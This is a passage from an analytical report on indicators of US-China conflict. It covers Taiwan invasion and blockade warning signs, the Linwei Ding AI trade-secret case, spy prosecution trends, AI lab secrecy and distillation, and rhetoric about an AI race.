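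He applied the list when he wrote it, in October 2022. An attack in early 2024 would have required several of these steps by then, and he saw none of them. He was right that no attack was coming, but this is weak evidence for the list because most predictions of peace turn out to be right.

The list is based on reasoning about what a war would require, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 that could be used to test it. One item has already given a false alarm. China stopped releasing soldiers from service in 2007, while pressuring Taiwan before the island's elections, and no war followed.

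### What Russia did before it invaded Ukraine

Russia's preparations in 2021 and 2022 are the best recent test of an invasion checklist, although Russia attacked across a land border. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes two separate build-ups.

Russian troops gathered near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, supposedly for exercises. US intelligence suggested that President Putin might use a speech on 21 April to justify an attack, and Biden called him to propose a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced that the exercises were over. Anyone who had predicted war that spring was wrong, but Russia invaded ten months later.

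The second build-up began in September 2021 and was hard to ignore within a month. These are the preparations that matter most for Culver's list:

| Preparation | Russia in 2021–22 |
|---|---|
| Massing of troops | From September 2021 |
| Expansion of the reserves | Before the invasion, through a new programme |
| Medical supplies and blood near the border | By late January 2022 |
| Protection of the economy from sanctions | From 2014, but most observers thought it defensive |
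| Withdrawal of assets from abroad | Largely absent; Western governments froze about $300 billion of central bank reserves |
| National mobilisation | Absent; a partial call-up came seven months after the invasion |

Russia skipped two of the most conspicuous steps, probably because Putin expected a short war. Moscow estimated that only 10% of Ukrainians would resist. This is a problem for Culver's list, because a leader who wrongly expects a quick victory may not make the preparations that a long war requires. Even so, the military build-up was visible for about five months.

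### What Washington and London concluded

The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, sent warnings to Kyiv at the end of October 2021. In November Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow, and Burns told him on his return that he thought Putin would invade. That month Britain's defence secretary told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that only the timing of a Russian invasion was still in doubt. The American and British governments believed Russia needed about two more months to be ready.

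Satellite pictures showed tens of thousands of Russian troops moving toward the Ukrainian border. None of the intercepted military messages mentioned an invasion, but some made little sense unless one was planned. In early January 2022 the Americans learned that Russia planned to attack through Belarus, land troops at an airport outside Kyiv and assassinate Zelensky.

Putin's decision to invade was much harder to detect. In December the two governments had no solid evidence that he had made one, and the CIA never established when he did. The Intercept (2022) reported two weeks after the invasion that the build-up was much easier to monitor than Putin's intentions. American officials thought the attack might come on 20 January or 16 February, but it came on 24 February.

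### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

The French ambassador in Kyiv, Etienne de Poncins, said later that his government had "all the same information about the troops at the border". It disagreed about what Putin was thinking. French and German intelligence took the build-up as a bluff to put pressure on Ukraine, and they had several reasons:

- They thought an invasion would fail. Even if only 10% of Ukrainians resisted, that was 4 million people, far more than Russia's force could control.
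- They remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The Americans often hid where their most sensitive information came from, so allies had to take it on trust.
- Earlier alarms had come to nothing. Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, later remarked that the Americans and British had got the timing wrong before.

Poland, usually more suspicious of Russia, doubted there would be a full-scale attack until the last two weeks before the invasion. Its intelligence service had watched the Russian troops in Belarus and found many new recruits who were short of fuel, ammunition and training. The force looked to the Poles like a distraction from a smaller attack in eastern Ukraine.

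Zelensky also feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that this was Putin's real aim. His commander-in-chief wanted martial law so that he could move troops, but Ukraine's security council rejected it two days before the invasion. The commander thinks the delay badly hurt Ukraine. One general in Ukrainian military intelligence disagrees, saying that if the government had openly raised the alarm, millions would have fled and the country would probably have fallen.

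Those who doubted that Russia would invade were largely right about the military odds, since Russia failed to take Kyiv. The Americans and British correctly predicted the invasion but expected the capital to fall quickly. The doubters wrongly assumed that Putin saw the same odds they did. The likely failure of an attack is weak evidence that a leader won't order it, unless we know what the leader believes about its chances.

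### How much warning Taiwan would have

Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at the think tank Defense Priorities, expects much less notice than Culver does. Chinese ports are full of suitable ships, and he thinks China could assemble them into invasion fleets "within days". Defense Priorities' *The red flags that will tell us when China’s actually ready* (2024) reports his view that the final signs would probably appear over a period of hours.

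American and Taiwanese military officials similarly believe the PLA could begin a blockade within "a matter of hours" and might need only "minimal conversion time" before an attack, according to *Chapter 11* (2025) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. The commission saw no indication that China was planning an imminent attack, as Taipei Times (2025) reported, but it said the United States and its partners could no longer count on ample time to prepare.

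Culver and Goldstein disagree mainly about what kind of war Beijing would plan for. Culver thinks Russia's failure in Ukraine has made Beijing more cautious and that it would therefore prepare for a long war. An American official quoted in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) believes China learned from Ukraine and Iran that it must move fast once an invasion begins. If that official is right, China might skip national mobilisation, as Russia did.

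But even a quick invasion would have to carry a large army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Troops would have to board, ships would need fuel and ammunition, and doctors would need somewhere to treat the wounded. These preparations would probably give weeks of warning, less than Culver expects but more than Goldstein does.

New equipment may shorten that time. In March 2025 China linked three landing barges into a pier about 820 metres long, which could reportedly unload hundreds of armoured vehicles a day. The pier would let the PLA bring heavy equipment ashore without first capturing a port.

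A blockade or a quarantine needs far less preparation than an invasion. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships on a legal pretext, while a blockade would use military force and is generally an act of war. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Taiwan scenarios 2*, based on a war game held there, lists different warning signs for each.

| Action | Warnings ASPI expects |
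|---|---|
| Quarantine | Claims of smuggling or biological threats from Taiwan; coast guard ships near its southern ports; navy ships in the straits to its north and south |
| Blockade | Claims that Taiwan has crossed a red line; navy and coast guard ships on both sides of the island; repeated flights; cyberattacks on banks, media and government |
| Invasion | Amphibious ships and missile units moving forward; field hospitals, fuel convoys and engineers near the ports |

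The signs of a quarantine look a lot like China's normal activity. China already accuses Taiwan's government of provocation and sends coast guard patrols east of the island. ASPI expects logistics units to gather quietly in every scenario, but a quarantine would hardly need field hospitals or a national call-up.

### Too many alarms

Repeated warnings can make people less likely to react to a real one. In The Diplomat's *Left on Read*, Noah Reed and Jonathan Walberg compare Taiwan's constant reports of Chinese flights to the boy who cried wolf. They add that American officials have described an urgent threat for so long that Taiwanese people might ignore a real alarm.

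False alarms can also put the United States at a military disadvantage. If it mistook a Chinese drill for an invasion and rushed aircraft and air defences to the region, it would show Beijing how it planned to respond to a real one, which gives Beijing a reason to stage feints.

Reed and Walberg recommend scepticism about Chinese military activity. That is sensible for routine flights, but Zelensky and the European governments were also sceptical in 2022 that Russia would invade, and they were wrong. Reed and Walberg's other proposal, a framework that separates routine activity and provocations from real preparations for an invasion, is better. Culver's list already does much of this, because it leaves out daily flights and counts steps such as halting training and calling up reservists.

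### The signs in China in 2025 and 2026

China has not ordered national mobilisation. The evidence on the steps that would come before it is mixed, and outsiders would struggle to rule out some of the less visible ones, such as keeping soldiers past the end of their service.

Munitions are the most worrying item. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said on 5 December 2026 that China had added more than 800 ballistic missiles and more than 30 warships in 18 months (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). This is a large build-up but not necessarily a sudden increase, because China has been expanding its forces for decades and Paparo gave no figure for the previous 18 months.

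Paparo said China's training in 2026 was its largest ever, and more of it involved several services together. This is mild evidence against an invasion in the next few months, because on Culver's timetable China would stop most regular training three to six months before invading. Over several years, the training is a threat, as Paparo presented it, because the PLA's services are getting better at working together.

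One of DiPippo's financial signs, a suspension of key exports, has already appeared for another reason. China limited exports of metals and rare earths because of the dispute over trade and chips, so an analyst who read the limits as preparation for an invasion would have raised a false alarm.

American assessments of Beijing's intentions became calmer during 2026:

- In December 2025 US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimated that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Taipei Times (2025) noted a qualification in the same assessment, that Chinese leaders were unsure the PLA could seize Taiwan while also holding off the United States.
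- In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies said China had no current plan to invade in 2027, as Reuters (2026) reported. They also said it had no "fixed timeline" for unification, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).
- By October 2026 American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, The Straits Times reported.

The Pentagon described what China wants to be able to do, and the intelligence agencies described what it plans to do, so both assessments can be right. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists thought the March assessment was wrong. The agencies also said Chinese officials know that an invasion would carry a high risk of failure. This is a better argument than the one European governments made about Russia because it concerns what Chinese officials believe, but it still depends on whether Xi hears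 their doubts.

The purge of senior officers makes this harder to judge. Investigations and expulsions had reduced the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, from seven active members to two, one of them Xi. Officials told Reuters that the purge had delayed the PLA's preparations. The US Department of Defense thought the investigations would very likely disrupt the PLA in the short term, but might make it more capable if they removed the causes of corruption.

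In the short run the purge probably makes an invasion less likely, because few leaders would start such a difficult operation with so many commanders missing. But it may leave Xi with fewer people willing to tell him a plan is bad. Putin planned his invasion with a tiny group, and many senior officials learned of it only days before.

American officials now see Taiwan's 2028 presidential election as the next important moment. They expect Beijing to consider using force more seriously if the ruling party wins a fourth straight term, particularly under President Lai. The party won 10 of Taiwan's 22 top local posts in November 2026, up from five in 2022, and Ha concludes that it is now more likely to win in 2028.

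On Culver's timetable, Beijing could hardly invade before 2029 if it waited for the election result before preparing. To attack in 2028, it would have to increase munitions production in 2027, before it knew who had won, unless it already has enough. Missile production therefore deserves particular attention in 2027, though it will be hard to tell an increase meant for an invasion from the long build-up.

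### How reliable the signs are for an invasion

Large invasions usually follow visible preparations. Iraq gathered troops on Kuwait's border about two weeks before it invaded in August 1990, though many officials thought it was bluffing. Argentina gave only a few days of warning before it seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, but it faced fewer than 100 marines and needed only a small force. Taiwan has a large army, so an invader would need far more preparation.

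War preparations produce fewer false alarms than talks or exercises, but they did produce them with China in 2007 and Russia in April 2021. India was another case. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, it sent about half a million troops to the border with Pakistan, kept them there for ten months, and then withdrew them without a war.

China has not mobilised nationally without going to war in the 47 years since 1979, but that record is too short to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6% a year. Even at that rate, if mobilisation preceded 90% of wars, the likelihood ratio would be about 14, enough to raise a yearly war risk of 1.3% to about 16%. The true ratio is probably much higher, because mobilisation costs so much that false alarms should be rare. However, the 90% may be too high, since Russia invaded Ukraine without first mobilising.

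On its own, a field hospital or a blood drive is weaker evidence, because China could also need it for an earthquake or an exercise. Several such steps at once, near the ports facing Taiwan, would be alarming. The financial signs probably wouldn't appear before an invasion. DiPippo thinks Beijing might delay its financial preparations until the fighting started, to keep its plans secret and avoid frightening the markets.

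Munitions preparations could give a year's warning and mobilisation several months, if China takes those steps at all. A few weeks seems more realistic for the steps it could not skip. Warning of the decision itself could come only days ahead, as in Ukraine.

Faking an entire mobilisation would be very expensive, but a government can lie about the purpose of a real one. On 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion, Russia announced that some of its troops were going home. Outsiders are more likely to misjudge the purpose of the preparations than to miss them. French intelligence saw the Russian build-up clearly but thought it was a bluff.

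### How reliable the signs are for a blockade

Most of Culver's signs might not appear before a blockade. President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba on 22 October 1962, and it began two days later without national mobilisation. The Soviet Union gave more notice in Berlin in 1948, when it interfered with traffic into the western part of the city for almost three months before closing the land routes. China could similarly build up to a blockade of Taiwan by gradually inspecting more ships.

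Exercises such as Justice Mission show that false alarms are common. A change in the behavior of China's coast guard would be better evidence than another large fleet. If its crews began boarding foreign cargo ships bound for Taiwan's main ports, the quarantine would already have started.

The warning time could therefore be hours or days. It would be longer if Beijing expected the United States to break the blockade by force, since China would then have to prepare for a wider war. Observers might see more missiles, dispersed aircraft and field hospitals before the blockade began.

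Beijing could easily disguise a quarantine as a drill or a customs inspection, then stop after a week and say it had planned to. Washington could just as easily mistake a drill for a blockade, and if it then sent warships to escort cargo vessels, it could cause the confrontation it was trying to prevent.

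## Spy prosecutions and closed laboratories: the Linwei Ding case

American prosecutors announce spy cases in press releases, so these cases are easier to count than preparations for war, which governments hide. A run of arrests can look like proof that a rivalry is becoming more hostile. The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who copied trade secrets from Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage, the first such verdict in an AI case, but the judge overturned that part of the verdict in August.

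### What Ding took, and for whom

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. According to prosecutors in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he copied text from internal files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This got them past Google's leak-detection software. The files covered Google's own AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

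About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he was running his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He presented it to investors in Beijing that November, with a document saying that the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In December, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer that month and resigned less than two weeks later.

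Accounts of the amount he took vary. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files. After the verdict, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reported more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gave a government figure of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The larger page count may include material that was not a trade secret. File counts are an unreliable measure of Chinese spying, since the count for this one theft more than doubled after the theft had ended.

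The evidence of a link to the Chinese state was thin. To prove economic espionage rather than trade-secret theft, American prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. Ding's prosecutors pointed out that he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. They also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities build a supercomputer and design chips. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

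Judge Vince Chhabria objected that Ding had finished uploading by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his plans for the Chinese state came from that autumn. Prosecutors answered that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never made that argument to the jury. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

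The seven convictions for theft stand, though Ding is appealing them. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

China could still benefit from a theft it did not order. A talent programme that advertises money and status for people who return with useful knowledge may encourage some of them to steal it. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think-tank report, treats insider theft, cyber intrusions and disguised technology transfer as parts of one "espionage ecosystem" that Beijing operates. That may be right about the overall effect. But a theft by an engineer trying to get rich is poor evidence of what Beijing has decided to do, which is what someone looking for a slide toward conflict wants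 to know.

### Four years from the first upload to the sentence

| Event | Date | Months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Ding first uploads files | 21 May 2022 | 0 |
| Last upload in the indictment | 2 May 2023 | 11 |
| Grand jury indicts him | 5 March 2024 | 21 |
| Prosecutors add espionage charges | February 2025 | 32 |
| Jury convicts him | 29 January 2026 | 44 |
| Judge sentences him | 1 September 2026 | 51 |
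| US sanctions his company and its backers | 19 October 2026 | 53 |

Ding began copying files almost five months before the United States issued its first broad chip controls in October 2022, so he was not responding to them. Someone who first heard of him at his arrest in March 2024 could easily have thought he was. The timing could mislead in the same way when prosecutors raised the number of charges from four to 14 in February 2025, because the conduct had ended more than a year earlier.

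The later dates are also a poor guide to relations between the two governments. The jury reached its verdict during the trade truce, and the judge passed sentence just over three weeks before Xi visited Washington. The October sanctions may not be the new political decision they appear to be, since the State Department said that a law signed in January 2023 required them, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

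Other cases took longer. Yuanjun Tang informed on fellow Chinese dissidents in New York from at least 2018 to 2023, and a judge sentenced him to probation in November 2026 (Neumeister 2026, *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US*). The first American espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company, over DuPont's process for making a white pigment, lasted 15 years before the Justice Department dropped it mid-trial. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a note by the law firm Sidley, calls the decision a remarkable about-face.

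### More spying or more spy-hunting

No official series gives annual counts of Chinese espionage cases, so observers combine figures that measure different things. John Brown, then head of counterintelligence at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), gave the arrest figures below in February 2020. *MIT Technology Review* counted the new cases in 2020, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes the FBI's director on investigations.

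| Period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2014 | FBI arrests in China-related cases | 15 |
| Fiscal year 2019 | FBI arrests in China-related cases | 24 |
| October 2019 to early February 2020 | FBI arrests in China-related cases | 19 |
| 2020 | New cases under the China Initiative | 31 |
| January 2022 | Open FBI investigations of Chinese theft | Over 2,000 |

Arrests rose quickly, but prosecutors were also looking harder for cases. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative and told prosecutors across the country to look for economic espionage linked to China. By December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* had found 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that prosecutors later used against Ding.

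About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many of the others were in China, out of reach, or still awaiting trial, so courts had not cleared them. But the cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. Many concerned ties to China that scientists had left off grant applications. Rowe, a law professor who studied the prosecutions, found that no professor was charged with economic espionage.

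The first of these cases to reach trial was against Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher. The FBI had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. That July, the Justice Department had dropped charges against several scientists accused of hiding their military service on visa forms. Law360's *'Overheated'* describes documents showing that people inside the FBI had doubts about those prosecutions.

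ASEE Prism (2022) reported that the Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" in February 2022 after a review and returned to its earlier emphasis on espionage and trade-secret theft. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that grouping cases under one country had created a perception of bias, although he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute. An analyst counting China Initiative cases would have recorded a surge in 2020 and nothing after February 2022, even though China's spying probably neither surged in 2020 nor stopped in 2022.

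Prosecution records over longer periods are also hard to interpret. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a 2018 study of Economic Espionage Act cases, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. That rise could reflect more theft for China, more attention to Chinese suspects, or both. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria, a federal judge, said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country.

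Sorting cases by the date of the crime rather than the date of the arrest can help distinguish a rise in spying from a rise in prosecutions. Conviction rates also help. If spying has increased and prosecutors apply the same standards, they should win about as often as before, whereas a rise in weak cases should lower the rate. The academic cases of 2020 and 2021 look more like a rise in weak cases. Neither method counts spies who are never found, or hackers who work from China and never face trial.

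### Chip smuggling and the autumn of 2026

Smuggling cases have a further complication because the crime is new. Before October 2022, exporters could legally send most AI chips to China, so the number of cases was bound to rise from zero once the rules existed. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

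The cases have since reached more prominent people. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan. These cases show that Chinese buyers badly want the chips and that investigators have become more active. Each new export control creates new ways to break the law, so a smuggling case adds little to what an analyst already knows from the controls.

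In the autumn of 2026, American courts also sentenced several people for working for Beijing. On the day Ding was sentenced, another court gave a two-year sentence to an American who had lived in China, according to the Department of Justice's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026). Two more men were sentenced on 30 October, according to the department's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents* (2026), and Tang two weeks later. During those weeks, Xi visited Washington and the two governments prepared for the Shenzhen summit.

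### The accusation of copying by distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's code or weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), so it doesn't need an insider like Ding.

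American developers do not sell their leading models in China, so Chinese companies have to get access indirectly. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November 2026 that in July talks, before the September accusation, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They are right that developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, but this does not answer the complaint about fake accounts.

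The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible because Chinese laboratories also publish original methods, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributed.

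The security agencies escalated the language by treating what had been largely a dispute over terms of service as a matter of national security. But the White House had made a similar accusation earlier in the year, and Xi still came to Washington just over two weeks after the agencies made theirs. It would have been more alarming if either government had put the visit at risk over the accusation.

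### What China discloses

China's spy cases are much harder to count. Courts usually hear them in secret, and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency, chooses which ones to publicise. In July 2023 a revised law widened the definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security. A month later the ministry opened a public account on WeChat, the country's main messaging service, and accused two Chinese citizens of working for the CIA. In March 2025 it said a court had sentenced a former research engineer to death for selling secrets abroad.

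The number of announced cases therefore rose partly because the ministry had started announcing them. The ministry may be trying to deter its own citizens, and outsiders cannot check whether spying increased.

Both governments have also exchanged convicted spies to settle disputes. In November 2024, less than two weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima, China released three Americans, two of them imprisoned for espionage, and the United States freed Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer serving 20 years for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets. Xu's conviction in 2021 had looked like a low point in relations, but it gave the United States a prisoner to trade three years later.

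Limits on travel may be a better sign of how Beijing regards AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because the authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets or Washington might detain one as a bargaining chip. The same month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

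The Manus restriction concerned a business deal, and the earlier restrictions were standing precautions. The Soviet evacuation of advisers' families from Egypt in 1973, by contrast, was sudden and made sense only if war was close. A Chinese order calling home the many researchers who already work in American laboratories would be more like that evacuation.

### The Year of the Spy

American newspapers called 1985 the "Year of the Spy" because there were so many espionage arrests. In May the FBI arrested John Walker, a retired naval officer who had sold the Soviet Union the keys to American codes. Three other famous arrests followed within five days in late November.

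| Arrested in 1985 | Spied for | Began spying |
|---|---|---|
| John Walker, 20 May | Soviet Union | 1967 |
| Jonathan Pollard, 21 November | Israel | 1984 |
| Larry Wu-tai Chin, 22 November | China | By the early 1950s |
| Ronald Pelton, 25 November | Soviet Union | 1980 |

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held their first summit in Geneva from 19 to 21 November. Relations improved over the next two years, and in December 1987 the two men signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. An analyst who treated the arrests as a sign of approaching conflict would have issued a warning just as the danger was falling.

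Two of the four spied for countries that were then friendly with Washington. Walker had been spying for almost 18 years. The worst spying of the Year of the Spy did not make the news that year. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both offered secrets to Moscow in 1985, and some of the Soviet citizens they betrayed were executed. The FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994 or Hanssen until 2001.

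Even a retaliatory arrest did not stop US-Soviet relations from improving. In August 1986 the FBI arrested a Soviet physicist who worked at the United Nations, and a week later Soviet officers seized an American journalist in Moscow. The governments settled the matter within about a month, and Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

Closed laboratories could be a better sign than prosecutions because secrecy begins when the work becomes important, while a trial comes years later. The best-known example involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library to see how Western scientists had responded to the discovery. He found nothing on splitting uranium by the leading American and British researchers,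 concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April.

He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on the subject. His letter may not have changed Soviet policy, because Soviet intelligence had already obtained British documents about the bomb in the autumn of 1941.

Flyorov could infer so much from the silence because he knew how much scientists normally published. They had published about 100 papers on splitting uranium in 1939 alone. Publication stopped abruptly at rival universities at the same time, and none of them had a product to protect. The United States was already at war, so Flyorov was inferring only that a weapon was being developed, not whether a war would start.

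AI laboratories have closed more gradually, and for several reasons:

- **Unpublished research.** When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months.
- **Hiring.** The same newspaper reported in June 2024, three months after Ding's arrest, that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more strictly because of Chinese espionage.
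- **Access.** By July 2025 OpenAI was letting only selected employees discuss some projects, using fingerprint checks and keeping sensitive systems off the internet, again according to the Financial Times.

Ordinary business reasons explain much of this. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model wants to keep its methods from domestic competitors. Security also has to stop people with no connection to China. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported that in October 2026 a court kept a former OpenAI engineer in custody over a recording device hidden in a conference room, and that prosecutors cited his ties to Saudi Arabia. The Ding case also helped cause the stricter hiring, so an analyst who counted both as warnings would count some of the same evidence twice.

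Guarded data centres are more expensive and so could be more informative. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security, from keeping out amateurs to withstanding a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. It estimates that the highest level would take at least five years to reach and require help from national security agencies. Reaching it would also slow a laboratory's research, which few companies would accept merely to annoy a competitor.

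Guards, background checks and isolated networks protect a developer's secrets from theft. A developer would put a data centre underground, or place air defences beside it, only if it expected somebody to try to destroy it. Such measures would fit the fear of preventive sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their location matters, however. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, so defences there would not need to be explained by a threat from China.

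In 1985, scientific secrecy was a less misleading sign of US-Soviet relations than spy arrests were. In August 1982, when relations were tense, the Pentagon had about 100 papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego to keep them from the Soviet bloc. In September 1985, two months before the Geneva summit, Reagan signed a directive that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Secrecy was therefore easing as relations improved, while arrests were rising toward their peak. This is only one small comparison, and the directive was not simply a result of better relations, because universities had lobbied hard for it.

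### Spy cases and secrecy as warnings of war

Spy cases have preceded some wars. In June 1941 the FBI arrested members of a 33-member German spy ring, and a jury convicted the last of them on 13 December, two days after Germany declared war on the United States. The FBI also arrested a Japanese naval officer, Itaru Tachibana, in Los Angeles that June. The State Department had him sent home without a trial to protect its negotiations with Japan, and so suppressed a sign of conflict six months before Pearl Harbor.

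American prosecutors have brought cases linked to China in every recent year, and none led to war. As a warning sign, prosecutions therefore have a yearly false-alarm rate close to 100%, so their likelihood ratio cannot be much above 1, even if every war followed a prosecution. An unusual surge should in principle be a better warning sign, but the surges of 1985 and 2020 were both false alarms.

Nobody has counted how often laboratories become more secretive before wars. Companies and governments keep a great deal of research secret in peacetime, so a ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for the changes at AI companies so far. A sudden, government-ordered halt to publication across competing laboratories would justify a higher ratio, especially if Chinese developers, who have published many of their models openly, stopped at the same time. Such a halt would mainly be evidence of how much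 the two governments valued AI, and would be little help in predicting a war that began over Taiwan.

A prosecution can come after the events it might have warned of, because the spying it reveals may date from an earlier and quite different period. Secrecy can give years of warning. American physicists stopped publishing about five years before the United States used an atomic bomb. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, became public in September 2009, and American aircraft bombed it in June 2025. These intervals leave time to act but do not help anyone judge whether an attack will come this year.

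An American government would find it hard to fake a conviction, because a jury and a judge have to agree, and in Ding's case the judge did not. It can still choose whom to charge and when to announce the charges. China's Ministry of State Security has much more freedom, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. A laboratory can easily feign secrecy by publishing less, or hide a breakthrough by continuing to publish minor papers. Outsiders who see only the drop in publications could mistake a marketing decision for a military programme. They would learn more by watching the staff, for example whether well-known researchers disappear from conferences or foreign employees suddenly lose access.

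## Talk of national survival and belief in a decisive AI lead

Leaders' words are easier to collect than most other signs of rivalry, but harder to interpret. In September 2026 President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two months later a writer in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival. These statements give governments very different reasons to act, though an observer could count both as talk of a struggle for survival.

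### Two claims that sound alike

The race claim is that a rival's lead in AI threatens the nation. The takeover claim is that AI itself threatens everyone, whichever country builds it. Asking what would remove the danger helps tell them apart. A large enough lead would make the country safe if the race claim is right, but not if the takeover claim is right, because the system that escapes control could be the country's own.

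Only the race claim is a direct argument for confrontation. The takeover claim could lead to confrontation indirectly, for example if Washington thought a Chinese laboratory was about to lose control of a dangerous system and decided to sabotage the project. But the takeover claim is also a strong argument for talks, since no government could protect its people from a takeover on its own.

The clearest official call for an AI race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), along with long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies. The original Manhattan Project was a wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before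 Germany did, so the comparison treats AI as a weapon that one country must get first. But the commission can only make recommendations, and it has a standing mandate to look for threats from China.

Many politicians call for AI safety measures while also warning against losing the lead to China. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away". He also said that losing America's edge to China "would be a national security threat", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

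### Trump from July to November 2026

Trump has described AI as a race for years. He told an AI summit in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, according to remarks posted by the White House. A year later he said on CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

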